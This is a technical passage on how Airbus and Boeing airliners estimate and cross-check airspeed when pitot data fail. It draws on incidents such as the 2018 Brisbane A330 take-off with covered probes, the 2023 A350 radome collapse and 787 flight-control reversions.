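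Many crews would never reach the fourth step. The crews in BEA's 13 recorded events apparently skipped even the memorised actions, so a display that appears only at the end of the procedure would probably not have helped them.

### Why only below 25,000 feet

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2017-0257R1* (2018) states that the BUSS is for use below flight level 250 and disconnects above it. EASA does not explain the limit, but there are at least three good reasons to have one.

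One reason for the altitude limit is that the safe angle of attack falls as the Mach number rises. On the A330, it falls from about 10° at low Mach numbers to roughly 4.5° in cruise. A scale designed for low altitude would show green at angles that are dangerous in cruise, and correcting it would require the Mach number, which comes from the failed pitot probes. At a calibrated airspeed of 250 knots, an aircraft flies at Mach 0.45 at 10,000 feet, 0.60 at 25,000 feet and 0.74 at 35,000 feet. Limiting the altitude is therefore a crude way to keep the Mach number down without measuring it.

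Angle of attack is also a less precise measure of speed in cruise. A one-degree vane error amounts to only about 5 knots on approach, but in cruise it takes up most of the margin to the stall warning.

High-altitude icing usually clears within a minute or two, so a crew that holds pitch and thrust steady will usually get its airspeed indication back. Giving up all air data for the rest of the flight is a poor response to such a short failure. At lower altitudes, the cause is more likely to be a blockage that stays in place, such as an insect nest or a probe cover.

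These limits weaken the ATSB's argument that the 2009 Air France 447 accident over the Atlantic illustrates the value of the BUSS. The aircraft lost its airspeeds and stalled above 35,000 feet, where the crew could not have used the display. At most, the scale could have shown them that the wing was stalled once they had fallen below 25,000 feet, and only if they had switched off the ADRs on the way down.

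### Brisbane, 18 July 2018

The best-documented use of the Backup Speed Scale (BUSS) was on a Malaysia Airlines A330-300 that left Brisbane for Kuala Lumpur at night with 229 people on board and covers on all three pitot probes. A support engineer had fitted the covers soon after the aircraft arrived because mud wasps at Brisbane Airport can block a pitot tube within about 20 minutes. The airline's own engineer noticed the covers but forgot to ask about them. The captain briefly shone a torch on one side of the nose during his inspection, and the ground handlers skipped theirs.

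| Local time | Groundspeed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 23:31:05 | 9 kt | The take-off begins |
| 23:31:16 | 50 kt | A red "SPD" flag replaces the airspeed on both main displays |
| 23:31:18 | 57 kt | The captain says "speed, speed", quietly |
| 23:31:28 | 100 kt | The captain makes the routine 100-knot call |
| 23:31:43 | 153 kt | The aircraft passes the last speed at which the crew could safely stop |
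| 23:31:46 | 162 kt | The first officer, who is flying, begins to raise the nose |
| 23:31:53 | 179 kt | The first warning chime sounds |
| 23:43 | | The crew switches off all three ADRs |
| 00:33 | 152 kt | The aircraft lands at Brisbane |

The first officer probably did not know about the problem until the 100-knot call, which left him 15 seconds to understand it. Neither pilot made a clear decision to stop or to continue. The first chime sounded when the aircraft was already in the air and the flag had been on the displays for 37 seconds.

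At lift-off, the flight control computers rejected all three ADRs and changed to alternate law because measured airspeeds below 60 knots had made the angle-of-attack data invalid. Comparing the three speeds could not have exposed the fault, because all were absent or close to zero. The voting threshold on this A330 is 16 knots, rather than the 20 in the earlier worked examples, and a disagreement must last ten seconds for the first rejection and one second for the last two sources.

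The crew did not apply the memorised pitch and thrust. The first officer held a pitch of about 13° and then 9°, with slightly less than full thrust, and the aircraft probably exceeded its flap limit speed by up to 14 knots in the climb. The pilots began the unreliable airspeed procedure about three minutes after take-off and levelled off near 11,000 feet. They switched the displays between air data sources but found no working airspeed.

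Switching off the ADRs was irreversible, so the first officer handed over the controls, reread the procedure and confirmed the step with the captain before doing it. The coloured scale then appeared, with GPS altitude beside it. The crew asked for a block of airspace between 10,000 and 12,000 feet rather than a single level, and a controller read out their groundspeed.

The crew flew a straight approach of 20 nautical miles using the BUSS as the main speed reference and the pitch and thrust tables as a cross-check. The aircraft was still heavy with fuel and weighed 211.5 tonnes, above its maximum landing weight of 187 tonnes. It touched down at 152 knots, compared with about 143 knots for the same angle of attack at maximum landing weight. The scale allows for this difference automatically, whereas a pilot using the tables has to look it up. The aircraft then had to wait on the runway for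 a tug because it had no nose-wheel steering and its open landing gear doors were touching the ground.

ATSB found the BUSS "highly effective" in reducing the crew's workload. That is a fair reading of the flight, which became orderly after 23:43, but the conditions were easy. The night was clear, the wind was so light that groundspeed was nearly as good as airspeed, and the first officer had 4,583 hours on the type. Even with the BUSS on, the aircraft probably exceeded its flap limit speed again, by up to 5 knots, while descending through 7,500 feet. ATSB does not report where the pointer was, but one would expect a small excess because the aircraft was overweight and the scale does not account for weight.

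Three covers fitted before departure can block all the pitot tubes equally, contrary to a general claim that Airbus's safety magazine made in 2019, a year after the flight. The magazine argued that several tubes can never become blocked at exactly the same time and remain equally blocked, so the speeds would differ and the computers would detect the disagreement. The article was about simulator exercises in which the drain holes are blocked too.

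Most of the ATSB's criticism of the aircraft concerned the take-off. Airbus's manuals did not cover unreliable airspeed in their advice on when to stop a take-off, and the red flag appeared without a sound. Of eight Airbus take-offs with several false airspeeds, crews stopped only one at low speed and two above 100 knots, and continued the other five.

Airbus has since added a check against groundspeed, which doesn't depend on the three probes. According to a 2025 update to an entry in ATSB (2022), a modification published that April for the A330-900 rejects an ADR during take-off if its airspeed differs from groundspeed by more than 30 knots. If several ADRs fail this test below 80 knots, a chime sounds at once. At Brisbane, where the airspeeds were 30 knots or less, the alert would have come by about 60 knots groundspeed, some 24 seconds before the last safe moment to stop. Airbus expected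 to have the change ready in late 2026 for the A330-300, the version that flew from Brisbane.

### When the vanes freeze too

The BUSS uses the angle-of-attack vanes instead of the pitot probes, but the vanes are exposed to the same weather. EASA issued directive 2017-0257 for the A320 family on 22 December 2017, seven months before the Brisbane flight. Airbus had found that the BUSS may show false information if ice affects two of the vanes at the same time.

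This failure can be hard to see. Suppose two vanes freeze while the pointer is in the green, and the display uses their readings. If the aircraft then slows down, its true angle of attack rises but the pointer stays where it is. A pilot keeping the pointer in the green sees nothing to correct, and has already switched off the three airspeeds that might have led them to doubt the display. Vanes have jammed in service. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes*, a 2014 emergency order for the A330 and A340, followed a report of jammed probes on an A321.

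The 2017 directive gave airlines 30 days to add an emergency procedure to the flight manual and inform their crews, but required no new equipment. Airbus had already added the procedure to the manual in March. Under its note on frozen vanes, the crew must disregard the BUSS and fly by pitch and thrust if the pointer does not react when the pilot moves the stick forward or back.

The test is a good one because it can expose a common-mode failure that voting among the vanes would miss. Pulling the stick back raises the load factor, which requires a larger angle of attack, so a pointer that stays still is wrong even if all three vanes agree.

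A pilot who is flying smoothly expects a steady pointer and may have no reason to test it. The test may also fail to detect a vane that is slow rather than stuck, like the third vane on Air France 447. A crew that does find the fault has to return to the tables that the BUSS was meant to replace, so pilots still need to be able to fly by them.

EASA corrected the directive twice. The first version also covered aircraft without a BUSS, and a revision on 9 January 2018 removed them. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2018-0189* (2018), issued on 30 August, added some aircraft with a retrofitted BUSS that the earlier versions had missed. It also required airlines to remove the procedure from manuals where it did not belong. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2018) applied to 1,180 American aircraft in February, and its replacement in October applied to 1,250, at an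 estimated cost of $85 each.

All the corrected orders exempt aircraft with the "reversible BUSS", a later version that Airbus fits to new A320-family aircraft or installs on older ones. It lets the crew go back to normal air data in flight. That makes using the backup much less risky, since a crew can try it and return to the airspeed scale once the probes have cleared. If the pointer seems stuck, they can also check the three airspeeds again.

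Being able to switch back from the Backup Speed Scale does not protect it from frozen angle-of-attack vanes. EASA describes both versions as based on angle of attack and does not explain why the reversible one is exempt. The numerical airspeed estimate that Airbus developed later also depends on the vanes.

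## Digital backup speed: computing airspeed from angle of attack, weight and load factor

The digital backup speed combines angle of attack from the vanes used by the Backup Speed Scale (BUSS) with the aircraft's weight and load factor to calculate an airspeed in knots. It is the second step of a programme that Airbus' *Digest of available enhancements A330 A340 Family* (2026) calls Unreliable Airspeed Mitigation Means. The first step was the reversible BUSS, which crews turn on and off with dedicated pushbuttons. They no longer have to switch off all three air data references (ADRs), so the cabin pressure stays under automatic control.

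### From lift to speed

The calculation starts from the lift equation, nW = ½ρV²S·CL. Replacing the actual air density ρ with the sea-level density ρ₀, which the pilots' speed scale assumes, and solving for speed gives:

V = √(2nW / (ρ₀·S·CL))

V is now the equivalent airspeed, the speed at sea level that would produce the same force on the wing. At low altitude it is nearly equal to calibrated airspeed (CAS). In cruise, air compression makes CAS slightly higher, and a computer with altitude data can add the difference.

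Accelerometers measure the load factor n, and the aircraft's computers track the weight W by subtracting the fuel burnt. The wing area S is fixed. The computers find the lift coefficient CL from the angle of attack, which the vanes measure, using stored data for the current flap and slat setting. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* lists angle of attack, load factor, weight and configuration as the main inputs. A contributor to the pilots' forum thread *A320 Reversible Alpha Floor* adds GPS data.

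The conversion also depends on the Mach number, because a wing gains more lift per degree as it nears the speed of sound. But the Mach number depends on the speed the computer is trying to find. The computer can start with a guessed Mach number, calculate the speed, use that speed and the altitude to update the Mach number, and repeat. The answers converge quickly. If the guess is too high, the computer overestimates the lift coefficient, which makes the next speed lower.

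### An A320-sized example

Take an aircraft with a wing area of 122.6 square metres, cruising at 35,000 feet and Mach 0.78 with a mass of 65 tonnes. Its weight is about 637,000 newtons and its lift coefficient is 0.512. In level flight n is 1, so:

V = √(2 × 637,000 / (1.225 × 122.6 × 0.512)) ≈ 129 m/s

That is 250 knots, which corresponds to a CAS of 264 knots. On approach at 60 tonnes with full flaps, the same aircraft might fly at 135 knots with a lift coefficient of 1.62.

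The table shows how much an error in a single input changes the airspeed estimate. The lift slopes are typical values from wing theory, not Airbus data, and the cruise figures include the effect of the changing Mach number.

| | Cruise | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| True CAS | 264 kt | 135 kt |
| Lift coefficient | 0.51 | 1.62 |
| Gain in lift coefficient per degree | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Vane reads 1° too high | 20 kt too low | 4 kt too low |
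| Vane reads 1° too low | 26 kt too high | 4 kt too high |
| Weight 2% too high | 2 kt too high | 1 kt too high |
| Load factor 0.05 g too high | 5 kt too high | 3 kt too high |

In cruise, the computed airspeed is far more sensitive to angle of attack than to any other input. One degree changes the lift coefficient by about 20% in cruise but only about 6% on approach. The results agree well with the Air France 447 investigation's figures of about 25 knots per degree in cruise and 5 knots per degree on approach, although those apply to the larger A330.

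Weight errors matter much less, because the square root halves their effect. A 2 percent error in cruise is 1.3 tonnes, roughly a dozen passengers with their luggage, and shifts the computed speed by only 2 knots. Ignoring the load factor would cause a larger error. In a level turn banked at 30°, the load factor is 1.15, so an estimate that assumed 1 g would be about 7 percent too low, or 9 knots on approach.

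Airbus gives the accuracy as ±15 knots. In the cruise example, an angle-of-attack error of about two thirds of a degree is enough to cause a 15-knot error, compared with about four degrees on approach. Meeting ±15 knots is therefore much harder in cruise, and requires an accurate vane, a good correction for the airflow around the nose, and a good model of the wing's lift at high Mach number. Using the low-speed lift slope in cruise would make the computed speed about 14 percent too high.

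### A speed to fly and a check on the ADRs

The pilots can display the estimate on the normal speed scale and remove it, each with a separate pushbutton. A line through the last digit shows that the estimate is approximate. Airbus' *Digital backup speed on A320 family and A330 aircraft* (2020) notes that the crew can "still fly a speed", whereas the BUSS offers only a green band. Unlike the BUSS, the estimate is also available above 25,000 feet.

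The computers can compare the estimate with the three ADRs even when the estimate is not displayed. A flag on the speed scale marks a speed that fails the comparison. The central screen then shows the status of each ADR and of the backup, and which source the crew should select.

The main weakness of voting is that it can accept false speeds that agree with one another. Comparing the measured speeds with an estimate close to the true speed reveals the error, whether two false speeds outvote the correct one or all three are false. In a climb with completely sealed pitot tubes, for example, the measured speeds would be more than 15 knots wrong after about 1,400 feet. Errors smaller than the estimate's own inaccuracy can still go undetected.

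The equation does not work on the runway, where the wheels carry most of the weight, so Airbus' new take-off alert uses groundspeed instead. On aircraft with the digital backup speed, a flag also appears on the speed scale with the alert.

Ice on the vanes is still a weakness, as it was for the BUSS, but the symptoms of a frozen vane are different. When a pilot pulls back on the stick, the load factor and the lift coefficient should rise together, leaving the calculated speed almost unchanged. If the vanes are stuck, only the load factor rises. In the cruise example, a pull of 1.2 g would then make the estimate jump by about 20 knots, although the aircraft had hardly changed speed. In steady flight there would be no sign of the fault, and the computers might treat three correct ADRs as faulty because they disagreed with a false estimate.

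One remedy is to fit vanes of different designs, because weather that jams one design may not jam another. Airbus describes water droplets that lodge between the moving vane and its face plate, then freeze as the aircraft climbs. Its analysis found two Collins models potentially vulnerable to this, and Airbus offers a Thales vane for the standby position.

### Keeping the autopilot with less air data

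A single remaining ADR used to be no use to an Airbus autopilot, because nothing could confirm its airspeed. The digital backup speed can, and Airbus has used it to let the autopilot, autothrust and flight director continue in stages:

| Air data left | What the automatic systems still do |
|---|---|
| One ADR | Stay engaged, but cannot land the aircraft automatically |
| Only the digital backup speed | Stay engaged, but follow only targets the pilots select directly; no automatic landing |
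| None | Hold level flight and heading, with flaps and slats retracted |

In the first two cases, the autopilot can still fly a basic approach by following the radio beams of an instrument landing system, and a pilot then lands the aircraft.

In the third case the aircraft no longer has any measure of its airspeed. The autothrust sets power from the same pitch and thrust values that pilots use in the unreliable airspeed procedure, aiming for the middle of the flight envelope. The speed then largely corrects itself, because drag exceeds thrust if the aircraft is too fast and thrust exceeds drag if it is too slow. This balance is stable only above the speed of minimum drag, so the aircraft has to be flying at a reasonable speed when the data disappears, as Air France 447 was.

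Airbus calls this function Alternate Autopilot and offers it on A330-900s that already have the digital backup speed. Airbus' *A320 family Digest of available enhancements* (2026) also lists the backup speed, but the autopilot improvements it describes are for failures of the flight management system and the landing gear computers.

Separate software makes the autopilot disconnect sooner in some situations. According to the A330 digest, in alternate law it now disconnects 10 knots below the lowest speed the crew can normally select, or 6 knots above the maximum operating speed. The autopilot and flight director also disconnect if the stall warning sounds. After an automatic disconnection, the flight director no longer comes back by itself, as it did several times on Air France 447.

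### Automatic switching on the A350

Older Airbus types advise the pilots, who then select a source. The A350 selects one automatically, using a system called New Air and Inertia Automatic Data Switching (NAIADS). BEA's *Incident to the AIRBUS A350-900 registered F-HTYO operated by Air France* (2025) explains its logic. The flight control computers have five sources of airspeed: three ADRs, the standby instruments with their own pitot probe, and a backup speed that uses no pitot probe. They compare each source with a reference value calculated from the sources they have classified as valid, and reject any that deviates by more than a limit, which varies with the circumstances.

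| Valid sources | Flight control law | Protections | Autopilot and autothrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more | Normal | Available | Available |
| Two | Alternate | Available, possibly weaker | Available |
| Backup speed only | Direct | Lost | Lost |

The A350 computes its backup speed from angle of attack and weight at low Mach numbers, and from static pressure probes inside the engines at high Mach numbers. This division makes sense because, as the error table shows, angle of attack is a poor measure of speed in cruise. Airbus also argues that engines are less sensitive to debris than pitot tubes. The engine method is reliable only when the fan turns at 40 percent or more of its reference speed, and the fan may turn more slowly than that in a descent at idle.

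Airbus says its improvements to older aircraft bring them closer to the A350. The A330-900 has gone further than the A350 in one respect, since its Alternate Autopilot stays engaged when only the backup speed is left, whereas the A350's autopilot disconnects.

The A350 can recover from a reversion in flight, unlike the A330, whose reversions are latched. The A350's computers can accept a rejected source again, for both the displays and the flight control laws, and can return to normal law when three sources are valid.

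### A collapsed radome near Japan

On 28 May 2023 an Air France A350, registered F-HTYO, left Osaka for Paris with 323 people on board. Its weather radar failed during the climb and the crew turned back. As the aircraft descended towards 30,000 feet at 320 knots, the radome, the nose fairing that covers the radar, collapsed. A bird, probably a falcon, had very likely damaged it on an earlier flight. The deformed nose disturbed the air reaching the probes behind it. The air data sources therefore had a common cause of failure, but it affected each one differently as the angle of attack changed.

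| Time (UTC) | Event | Law |
|---|---|---|
| 03:17:41 | The radome collapses; the computers soon reject ADR 1 and ADR 3 | Normal |
| 03:21:26 | They have also rejected the standby source | Alternate |
| 03:25:14 | ADR 1 has recovered | Normal |
| 03:25:43 | They have rejected ADR 1 again | Alternate |
| 03:38:49 | ADR 1 has recovered again | Normal |
| 05:02:11 | They have rejected ADR 1 as the flaps extend | Alternate |
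| 05:03:56 | ADR 3 has recovered | Normal |
| 05:24:43 | The aircraft lands at Osaka | Normal |

The aircraft was in alternate law for about 19 of the 127 minutes between the collapse and the landing. If the reversion had latched, as it does on the A330, the aircraft would have stayed in alternate law for more than two hours. Each return to normal law came ten seconds after a source reappeared on the captain's display, and the second and third reversions came one second after a source disappeared from it. Delaying the return to normal law makes sense when a recovering probe may fail again, although ADR 1 still lasted only 38 seconds the first time it came back.

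The source of the captain's airspeed display changed automatically thirteen times. The computers never lost more than three of the five sources at once, so the backup speed never appeared automatically, but the crew selected it six times. The flight was therefore a demanding test of the switching and the return to normal law, but not of an aircraft flying on the backup alone.

When the flaps extended at 6,000 feet, the speed from ADR 1 dropped by about 30 knots within seconds, and the speed from ADR 2 by about 20. The autopilot and autothrust, which were using ADR 2, increased thrust and lowered the nose to hold altitude, apparently in response to a loss of speed that was at least partly false. The computers rejected ADR 1 after about 20 seconds but took about three minutes to reject ADR 2.

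Rather than wait, the pilots put the backup speed on the copilot's display, switched off the autopilot, autothrust and flight directors, and flew by hand to a safe landing at 248 tonnes, 41 tonnes above the normal maximum. BEA concludes that they could have kept the automatic systems on, because the switching was working, and that this would have left the crew more capacity for other tasks. That judgment is sound given the recorded data, but in the cockpit the pilots had just seen two speeds fall and the engines respond, and they had no message indicating that the computers were still working out which sources to use. They said that such a message would have reassured them.

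The crew also had reason to trust the backup speed, because they knew its probes were in the engines, away from the damaged nose, and they kept checking that the fans stayed above 40 percent. However, they did not switch off all three ADRs, as crews must when they continue flying on the backup. With any ADR still on, the display shows the engine-based speed at every Mach number and cannot change to the angle-of-attack method, which suits an approach better.

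The crew's manual wrongly stated that the flight control laws could never reuse a rejected source, so the pilots were surprised at 03:50 to find the aircraft back in normal law. In alternate law, the alert read "PROT LOST" even though the A350 keeps some protection. The pilots had seen the system demonstrated only once in simulator training, with sources that failed cleanly and stayed failed.

Airbus had left the pitch and thrust tables out of the A350's unreliable airspeed procedure because it thought crews would rarely need them. These pilots needed the tables and had trouble finding them. The approach table stopped at 210 tonnes, so they had to extrapolate. Airbus has since corrected the manual, extended the tables and added advice on a collapsed radome. Under that advice, crews should judge the airspeeds only when the flight path and flap setting are steady.

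BEA compared the event with a China Eastern flight from Madrid in June 2022. That A350 had less severe radome damage, and only ADR 2 was affected. Its speed drifted gradually from the other two, by no more than about 7 knots. The computers rejected ADR 2 in the climb and accepted it again in the descent, and the crew never touched the selector. The difference was smaller than the ±15 knots that Airbus quotes for the estimate on its older aircraft, so the computers probably detected the fault because the other two ADRs agreed closely. The backup speed is more useful when the ADRs all disagree or when those that agree are wrong.

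### The older fleet

Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) reports that 31 percent of A320-family aircraft and 11 percent of A330s have the digital backup speed, and that an A380 version is in development. It also says the function activates more than once a day across the fleet. That rate suggests that false or missing airspeeds are common enough to justify the function, but it does not distinguish a brief flag on one speed from the loss of all three, or show how often the estimate was right.

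The brochure's other headline figure, a 70 percent reduction in autopilot losses after system failures, is weak evidence about airspeed because it combines failures of air data, the flight management system and the landing gear. Airbus has said elsewhere that the flight management system accounts for most reported losses of automatic flight.

Adding the backup speed to an aircraft with suitable hardware requires a software update that takes five hours or less. Airbus sets pilot training at level B, which means aided instruction without a full flight simulator. The pilots of F-HTYO had received online lessons and a simulator demonstration but still switched off automatic systems that were working. Crews need less understanding of the system on the older aircraft, because the screen shows them which source to select rather than the system changing it automatically. But a crew may first see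 a flag on the speed scale during a real failure, when they also have several other alerts to deal with.

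## Synthetic airspeed on the Boeing 787

The Boeing 787 computes an airspeed without using its pitot probes and compares it with the measured one. On 21 December 2015, north of Australia, this comparison detected a false airspeed within seconds. The flight controls reverted to secondary mode anyway, because the test that triggers the reversion used only the measured speed.

### Voted airspeed and AOA speed

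The 787 calculates airspeed in two ways, according to ATSB's *Erratic airspeed indications, Boeing 787-8, VH-VKE* (2017). Three independent sets of pitot and static sensors feed a fault detection system, which turns their readings into a single voted airspeed. Separately, the aircraft uses angle of attack and inertial data to calculate a synthetic airspeed called AOA speed. If the two speeds differ widely, the crew gets the message "AIRSPEED UNRELIABLE" and the autopilot disconnects.

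Both pilots' displays normally show the voted airspeed, so if it were wrong, both pilots would see the same false number. The A330's displays use different sources, so the comparison with AOA speed is much more important on the 787.

According to Page (2021), a 787 first officer who writes for a travel website, the response depends on whether the computers can find a fault in the pitot data itself:

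| What the computers detect | Speed on the displays | What the crew is told |
|---|---|---|
| One pitot source differs from the other two | Voted airspeed from the other two | Nothing |
| Voted airspeed and AOA speed differ, with no fault found in the pitot data | Voted airspeed, until a pilot selects AOA speed | "AIRSPEED UNRELIABLE" |
| Faults in all three pitot sources | AOA speed, automatically | "NAV AIRSPEED DATA", with "AOA SPD" below the speed scale |

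The display therefore switches by itself only in the last case. When the two speeds disagree, the pilots have to decide which to believe. They switch off the automatic systems and set a memorised pitch and thrust (4° and 70 percent with the flaps up). Then they put AOA speed on one display, leave the voted airspeed on the other, and compare both with groundspeed.

Page assumes that one of the two speeds will be correct. That is likely but not certain, since the angle-of-attack vanes can freeze too. Even when the vanes work, AOA speed varies when the flaps move, the aircraft manoeuvres or the speedbrakes are out, according to the pilot training website SmartCockpit. An alert that reacted to small differences between the two speeds would therefore go off in ordinary flight.

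Reversion to secondary mode had a different trigger. If the voted airspeed fell to a set threshold, the computers treated it as "No Computed Data", meaning they had no usable airspeed. The flight controls reverted after a fraction of a second in this state, whatever the AOA speed was.

### North of Darwin

The aircraft that reverted in December 2015 was a Jetstar 787-8 carrying 302 people from Melbourne to Singapore. About four hours after take-off, it was at 40,000 feet, some 250 nautical miles north of Darwin. The crew had been steering around storms because an earlier directive on engine icing required 787s to avoid ice crystals. Then the weather radar showed an area of light rain (green) with patches of turbulence (magenta), too close to avoid.

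The turbulence grew from light to moderate, and the airspeed on both displays became erratic. The autopilot disconnected and the flight controls reverted within five seconds of the voted airspeed diverging from AOA speed. The voted airspeed was wrong for about 17 seconds, during which it twice entered the "No Computed Data" state for more than a tenth of a second. The ATSB concluded that ice crystals had affected all three pitot sources.

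The captain took control. The crew set pitch and thrust from the tables in their handbook and used the same tables to find the most accurate airspeed. By then all the readings seemed normal again, but secondary mode had latched.

An aircraft in secondary mode loses the autopilot, envelope protection, automatic speedbrakes, gust suppression, protection against striking the tail on the runway, and automatic corrections for pitch changes and for uneven forces in roll and yaw. The elevator and rudder are more sensitive at some speeds, and the yaw damper, which stops the aircraft from swaying from side to side, is less effective.

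The pilots would have had to fly by hand for about four more hours to reach Singapore. They dumped fuel to get down to the maximum landing weight and landed at Darwin without further trouble.

### A quarter of a second

The ATSB also describes two earlier 787 reversions to which weather likely contributed. On 13 March 2014, a 787 flying to Komatsu, Japan, met severe turbulence at 29,000 feet. Its voted airspeed dropped below 30 knots for 0.25 seconds, and the flight controls reverted. Four minutes later, the crew followed a published procedure and cycled the switch that disconnects the primary flight computers. Normal mode returned and remained active for the rest of the flight. On 12 May 2015, another 787 reverted in cruise, remained in secondary mode and continued to its destination.

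The 2014 recovery seems to conflict with the Darwin report's statement that, in the conditions of that flight, the crew could restore normal mode only on the ground. The ATSB does not explain the difference. If the same switch would have worked in December 2015, the diversion may have been unnecessary.

### Evidence that the trigger did not use

A voted airspeed of 30 knots in cruise cannot be true. A 787 typically cruises at about Mach 0.85 and 40,000 feet, where its calibrated airspeed is about 259 knots. At 30 knots, dynamic pressure and lift at the same angle of attack would both be about 1 percent of their normal values. The aircraft would be in near free fall, which its accelerometers would detect.

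The change was also impossibly fast. Slowing from that cruise condition to 30 knots in five seconds would take an average deceleration of about 4.5 g, which the inertial sensors would also have registered. The 787 therefore had enough information to identify the voted airspeed as false, as well as an estimate of the true speed. It used the estimate to alert the crew and disconnect the autopilot, but not to decide whether the flight controls should revert.

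The trigger makes sense as a test for missing data, since normal mode needs an airspeed, but it did not account for the aircraft's second airspeed, which was probably good enough for some of normal mode's purposes. A one-degree vane error changes AOA speed by roughly 25 knots in cruise. If a control law scaled its commands with the square of AOA speed, its estimate of elevator force would then be off by only about 20 percent. If it used a speed of 30 knots instead, the estimate would be off by a factor of about 75.

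There are reasonable arguments against connecting AOA speed to the flight controls. It is least steady in turbulence and manoeuvres, which is when a probe is likely to ice up in a storm. A frozen vane could also feed a false speed into a control law that had been working correctly. Secondary mode avoids both problems. But a designer who does not trust AOA speed enough to use it in the control laws could still use it to delay a reversion, particularly one that latches after a quarter of a second.

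### The danger of a hard push

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2016) addressed falsely low airspeed displays on the 787, a more immediate danger than the loss of the autopilot. The agency had received three reports of displayed airspeed dropping rapidly far below the true speed. The drops were consistent with a large amount of water in the probes, or with ice in two or three of them at once. On one of these flights, a pilot reacted by pushing the nose down hard with the autopilot still engaged.

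Lowering the nose is the right response to a real loss of speed near the stall, but at high speed a large, abrupt push or pull can load the structure beyond its strength. The false speed could also appear before any alert, because the computers needed time to detect the fault. The pilot of Air France 447 made the opposite error and pulled back, so crews do not all respond to false low airspeed in the same way.

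The directive gave airlines 15 days from 14 April 2016 to add a procedure called "Airspeed Drop" to the flight manual. Under the procedure, crews who see a sudden, unrealistic drop in displayed airspeed must "fly the airplane with normal pitch and power settings" and avoid large, abrupt movements of the control column. They must disconnect the autopilot before flying by hand. The FAA skipped the usual public consultation because it considered the risk serious, but it called the measure interim because Boeing was working on changes to the displays and alerts, the flight controls and the air data system.

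Abrupt control inputs can injure people even when the displayed airspeed is correct. *Final Report B788 (N796AV), en-route near Huesca NE Spain, 3 November 2019* (2021), by the Spanish accident investigator CIAIAC, describes a 787-8 whose speed rose unexpectedly as it descended towards Barcelona. The pilot's abrupt pitch response caused a rapid swing in vertical acceleration that seriously injured a passenger and a cabin crew member.

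### Boeing's two changes

Boeing first increased how long the voted airspeed must stay in the "No Computed Data" state before the flight controls revert. The ATSB does not give the new figure. Any delay well over a quarter of a second would have prevented the 2014 reversion, and probably the one near Darwin if the two drops there were similarly short. A longer delay would not help if a probe stays completely blocked. The A330 instead reverts at once and rechecks ten seconds later.

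A delay is a simple fix, but it doesn't use AOA speed. It also doesn't settle what the control law should use for airspeed during the delay, since the false reading is still there.

The second change in Boeing's revised software limits how quickly elevator feel, the artificial resistance in the control column, can lighten. The column is heavier at high speed, when a small elevator movement has a large effect. If the measured airspeed drops sharply, the computers lighten the column as if the aircraft had slowed down, and a startled pilot can then move it much too far.

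Limiting how fast the control column's resistance can fall means the computers don't have to decide whether a drop in airspeed is real. As a hypothetical example, suppose the resistance is proportional to the square of airspeed and may fall by no more than 2 percentage points per second. After 17 seconds without valid airspeed data, the column would still have about two thirds of its correct resistance. If the aircraft were really slowing from 259 knots by one knot per second, the resistance would need to fall by only 0.8 percent per second, so the limit would not interfere.

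A heavy column is a better safeguard than the procedure because it resists the push whether or not the pilot remembers the warning. Crews often skipped the memorised actions in the A330 events that BEA studied, and a pilot who pushes by reflex does so without checking the manual.

FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) proposed requiring new software for the flight controls, displays and alerts, and ending the requirement for the "Airspeed Drop" procedure once it was installed. Boeing had recommended installation within 12 months, and the FAA proposed six. The shorter deadline is weak evidence of concern about airspeed, because the same package dealt with other software deficiencies and with wing slats that could skew without an alert. The proposal came nearly four years after the interim warning, and the FAA later adopted the requirement in a final rule.

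### Staying in normal mode on an estimate

Boeing has also patented a way to use the estimate in the flight controls themselves. Boeing's *Flight control system for determining estimated dynamic pressure* works with dynamic pressure, the ½ρV² in the lift equation, and estimates it with an extended Kalman filter, a method that repeatedly predicts a measurement and corrects itself by the error:

1. Start with the previous estimate of dynamic pressure.
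2. Look up the lift and drag coefficients for the current angle of attack and control surface positions, using tables from wind tunnel and flight tests. Estimate thrust from engine speed and other data.
3. Calculate the forward and vertical accelerations that these forces should produce.
4. Compare them with the accelerometer readings, and adjust the estimate to reduce the difference.

For example, if the current airspeed estimate implies 0.9 g of lift but the accelerometers measure 1 g, the estimate is probably too low, so the filter raises it. Drag and thrust give the filter a second source of information.

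In the patent's example, the computers declare a common fault when the measured and estimated pressures differ by more than 50 percent for between 5 and 15 seconds. If the measured pressure is half the correct value, an airspeed of 259 knots reads as about 185 knots. The aircraft then enters an "extended normal mode", which uses the estimate in place of the pitot data instead of reverting immediately.

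A related patent, *Flight control system for determining a common mode pneumatic fault* (2021), describes a faster test based on rates of change, which shortens the several seconds for which a pilot could otherwise see a false speed. The computers also estimate angle of attack from the measured pressure. When the pressure reading falls falsely, the wing appears to be supporting the same weight at a much lower airspeed, so the estimated angle rises sharply. A sharp drop in pressure together with a sharp rise in this angle indicates that most of the probes have failed at once. In a real deceleration, both would change more slowly.

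*Apparatus, Systems, and Methods for Managing Common Mode Pneumatic Events*, a 2021 patent application, adds conditions for trusting the estimate. The estimate must be plausible and must have agreed with the pitot data shortly before the drop. The computers may use it only for a limited time and a limited number of times per flight, and they return to the pitot data early if it agrees with the estimate again. If the blockage outlasts the time limit, the computers go back to the pitot data and the aircraft changes to secondary mode.

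The limits are meant to stop the estimate from hiding a lasting blockage from the crew. That aim is sound, but returning to a speed the computers have judged false is an odd way to achieve it. A message could tell the crew about the blockage while the display kept the estimate, without repeating the sudden drop in displayed speed that had led a pilot to push the nose down. None of these patents shows that the 787 in service works this way.

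The estimates also depend on inertial data, which can fail too. On 24 January 2025, a United 787-8 flying from Lagos to Washington deviated repeatedly from its altitude of 36,000 feet over about 12 minutes, injuring 16 people. AirlineGeeks' *System Issue Cited in United 787 Jolt* and FlightGlobal, both citing the preliminary investigation, report that both inertial reference units had failed earlier in the flight. Neither account mentions a false airspeed. But if ice had also blocked the pitot probes, the aircraft might have had no reliable AOA speed to check their readings against.

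## Whether to drop or keep envelope protections when the data are in doubt

The 787 north of Darwin lost its protections because its computers rejected the airspeed data. On three Airbus aircraft, two in 2008 and one in 2014, the computers made the opposite error and kept using a false angle of attack. One pitched down, injuring more than a hundred people, one descended while its pilot pulled back on the stick, and one crashed.

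### A threshold for dropping a protection

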